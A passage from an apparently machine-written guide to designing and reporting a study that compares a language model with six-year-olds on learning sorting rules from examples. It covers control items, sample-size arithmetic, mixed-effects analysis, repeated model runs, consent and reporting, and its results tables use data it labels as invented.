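The children have no time limit for each card. The model may write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, a limit it rarely reached in the pilot. It answers each item in a new conversation, so it can't learn from earlier ones. Children can remember earlier cards, so the researchers shuffle the order for each child and check whether scores rise or fall during a session.

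### Add control items

A wrong answer can have causes other than failing to learn the rule, so the study includes three controls:

- **Format:** The new creature is identical to one of the examples. Anyone who understands the boxes should get this right without working out a rule.
- **Perception:** The test-taker picks out the two creatures with the same kind of tail. A model that can't see the tails can't sort by them, however well it learns.
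- **No examples:** The boxes are empty. The average should be about 50%, and a higher score would mean that the pictures give the answer away.

Each child gets two format items and two perception items. The pilot children and the model take the version without examples. The main analysis leaves out the answers of any child who fails both format items. The researchers draw no conclusion about the model's learning if it fails more than half of its format items. They also report results separately for the rules whose features the model could see.

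A further check tests the analysis itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The sorting study can do this by comparing half of Model V's runs with the other half. If the analysis often shows a difference between such halves, it is flawed.

### Choose how to score

Each item asks for a single choice, so it can't earn partial credit. A success curve is more useful because the question is about learning. Every rule comes in three versions, with two, four or eight examples. A child sees only one version of each rule, since she might remember the rule, while the model answers all three in separate conversations.

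The main score is the average over the three versions. The researchers have to write this into the plan beforehand, or they could later pick whichever number of examples suits them.

### How many items does the study need?

For each item, the researchers subtract the children's average score from the model's. If the model always gets an item right and 70% of the children do, the difference is 0.3. If the model always gets it wrong and 60% of the children get it right, the difference is −0.6. The standard error of the average difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items.

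For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 make a result significant, and the other 0.84 ensure that four out of five studies reach that point. The smallest detectable gap is therefore

δ = 2.8 · s/√n

Miller gives a fuller version of this formula for comparing two models. Suppose s is about 0.5 in the pilot. Detecting a gap of 10 points then takes (2.8 × 0.5/0.1)² = 196 items. With 20 items, the smallest detectable gap is 2.8 × 0.5/√20 = 0.31, or 31 points. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of s, and if s is really 0.6, detecting a 10-point gap takes 282 items.

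The same arithmetic works for the 10-point margin. If the model and the children are equally good, a study whose smallest detectable gap is 10 points has an 80% chance of showing that the model is within the margin.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate how many items the comparison needs and simulate cases where the same items tend to be hard for both the children and the models. It can also correct for multiple comparisons, which the researchers would need if they tested six models and reported whichever came closest to the children.

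### Variation among children and among items

The formula treats the items as a sample from many possible items, but the children are a sample too. Another 144 children would have a slightly different average, even on the same items. If children's underlying abilities have a standard deviation t and the study tests C children, the standard error of the gap becomes

SE = √(s²/n + t²/C)

Suppose t is 15 points. With 144 children and 196 items, the smallest gap the study could detect is about 10.6 points, so it uses 240 children instead. No child could answer all 196 items, so each child gets a random 20, and about 12 children answer each item.

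| Items | Children | s | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 144 | 0.50 | 10 points |
| 240 | 12 | 0.64 | 17 points |
| 20 | 144 | 0.49 | 31 points |
| 20 | 12 | 0.50 | 34 points |

With only 12 children, s rises in the second row because each item's average is based on a single child's answer. The third row shows that many children can't make up for too few items. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of items would help more than doubling the number of children. It would also be cheaper, and no child would have to answer more questions.

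For the final analysis, the researchers use a regression that includes both kinds of variation:

log odds of a right answer = a + b·M + child + item + M·(item gap)

M is 1 for the model and 0 for a child, so b measures the overall gap. The "child" term accounts for some children being better than others, and the "item" term accounts for some rules being harder. The last term accounts for rules that are easy for children but hard for the model, or the reverse. Without it, b would look more certain than it is. The full version also has terms for the school and the number of examples, and the researchers convert its results back into percentage points.

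*DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in 54 languages, notes that mixed-effects models are standard in psycholinguistics. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used one to compare people with language models, accounting for variation among both participants and items.

### Ten runs are not ten children

Model V answers each version of each item ten times. The ten runs are not equivalent to ten test-takers, because they all come from the same network with the same training. If the model always gives the same answer to an item, the last nine runs add no information, and counting all ten as independent would make the standard error of its score √10, or about 3.2, times too small.

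Lin notes that repeated answers to the same prompt may be independent samples of what one model tends to say, but they aren't independent in the way different people's answers are. Running Model V 144 times would resemble testing one child 144 times, if she forgot each test immediately, and would provide no evidence about other models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

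Repeated runs are still useful because they reduce the effect of random variation in a model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. In Miller's 198-question example, collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By his formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. The remaining uncertainty comes from the questions, so the researchers first average the ten answers to each question and then compare the averages question by question.

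They also leave the model's temperature unchanged. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise choose the right box 60% of the time chooses it every time, and one that would choose it 40% of the time never does. The answers look more consistent, but the scores differ more from item to item. In another of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that remains however many answers the tester collects per item.

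### Consent, attention and cost

Unlike testing a model, testing children requires approval from an ethics committee and consent from parents. The children should also agree to take part, after hearing the study explained in words they understand, and be free to stop at any time. Every child should get a sticker, whatever her score, and nobody should tell her whether a computer did better. The consent form should cover sharing the children's anonymous answers so that other researchers can use them. Families who agree may differ from those who don't, so the report should say how many were invited.

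Six-year-olds also tire quickly. Unlike LEVANTE, the sorting study doesn't adapt its items to each child, which keeps the analysis simple but gives some children a run of hard ones. Each child therefore has two sessions of about ten minutes, on different days, and each session starts with an easy practice card. If a child stops early, the researchers keep the answers she has given. The items come in random order, so the missing ones won't be mainly the hard ones.

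If inviting, testing and recording each child takes two hours of staff time, the children's part takes 288 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. The model's part might take an afternoon. Researchers without the budget for this could use existing data such as LEVANTE's, which are free for non-commercial research. But LEVANTE's test items are public, so they may be in the model's training data.

### Models that disappear before publication

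Testing the children may take a school year, by which time Model V may have a successor. The researchers can reduce this problem by testing the model last. In their plan, they set a date on which they will test the developer's newest model, after a short pilot with the practice items. To keep the comparison fair, whoever adjusts the prompt must not see the children's results.

Researchers record the exact model version and the dates of testing, because providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends using a developer's programming interface instead of its chat website. The interface usually lets researchers select a version, and the website may add features such as memory of earlier conversations.

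If the items stay private, another team can reuse the children's answers by giving the same items to next year's model and comparing it with the same 144 children. Each new test increases the risk that the items leak, so later teams should add some new items and check whether a model does unusually well on the old ones.

### Report it in a form that others can check

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They cover how well developers report a test, not how good the test is, so a poor study could meet them. The three criteria for human baselines still suit a study of children well. Each lists the minimum details to report and the further details needed for full credit. All of these details must appear in the report itself, even if another paper already gives them.

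| What STREAM asks for | What the sorting study would report |
|---|---|
| Number of people, their qualifications and how they were recruited | 144 children aged 6 years 0 months to 6 years 11 months, tested in English; all 205 children of that age at six Leeds schools were invited |
| Human scores with their uncertainty, and differences from the model's test | Children 71%, model 69%, gap −2 points (95% interval −9 to +5); each child answered 20 items in one version, the model all 240 in three versions, ten times each; children heard the instructions, the model read them |
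| Time, resources and motivation | Two ten-minute sessions; no limit per card, typically 25 seconds used; no tools; a sticker for every child; five children stopped early |

For children, age and schooling replace qualifications. Other criteria cover the exact model version and the number of runs. STREAM also calls for developers to state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand. The sorting study's published plan provides both pieces of information.

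The success curve belongs in the report too:

| Examples shown | Children | Model V | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 58% | −8 |
| 4 | 71% | 70% | −1 |
| 8 | 76% | 79% | +3 |
| Average | 71% | 69% | −2 |

The interval for the average gap lies entirely above −10, so the invented data would support this conclusion: "On new sorting rules shown with two, four or eight examples, Model V's average score was no more than 10 points below that of six-year-olds at six schools in Leeds."

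The results would not support the claim that "Model V learns as quickly as a six-year-old." With two examples, the model was 8 points behind the children, and the interval of about −15 to −1 includes gaps larger than the margin. It caught up only when it had more examples. The study also counted only the examples on the screen, and Model V had seen far more pictures and text in training than any of the children in Leeds had seen.
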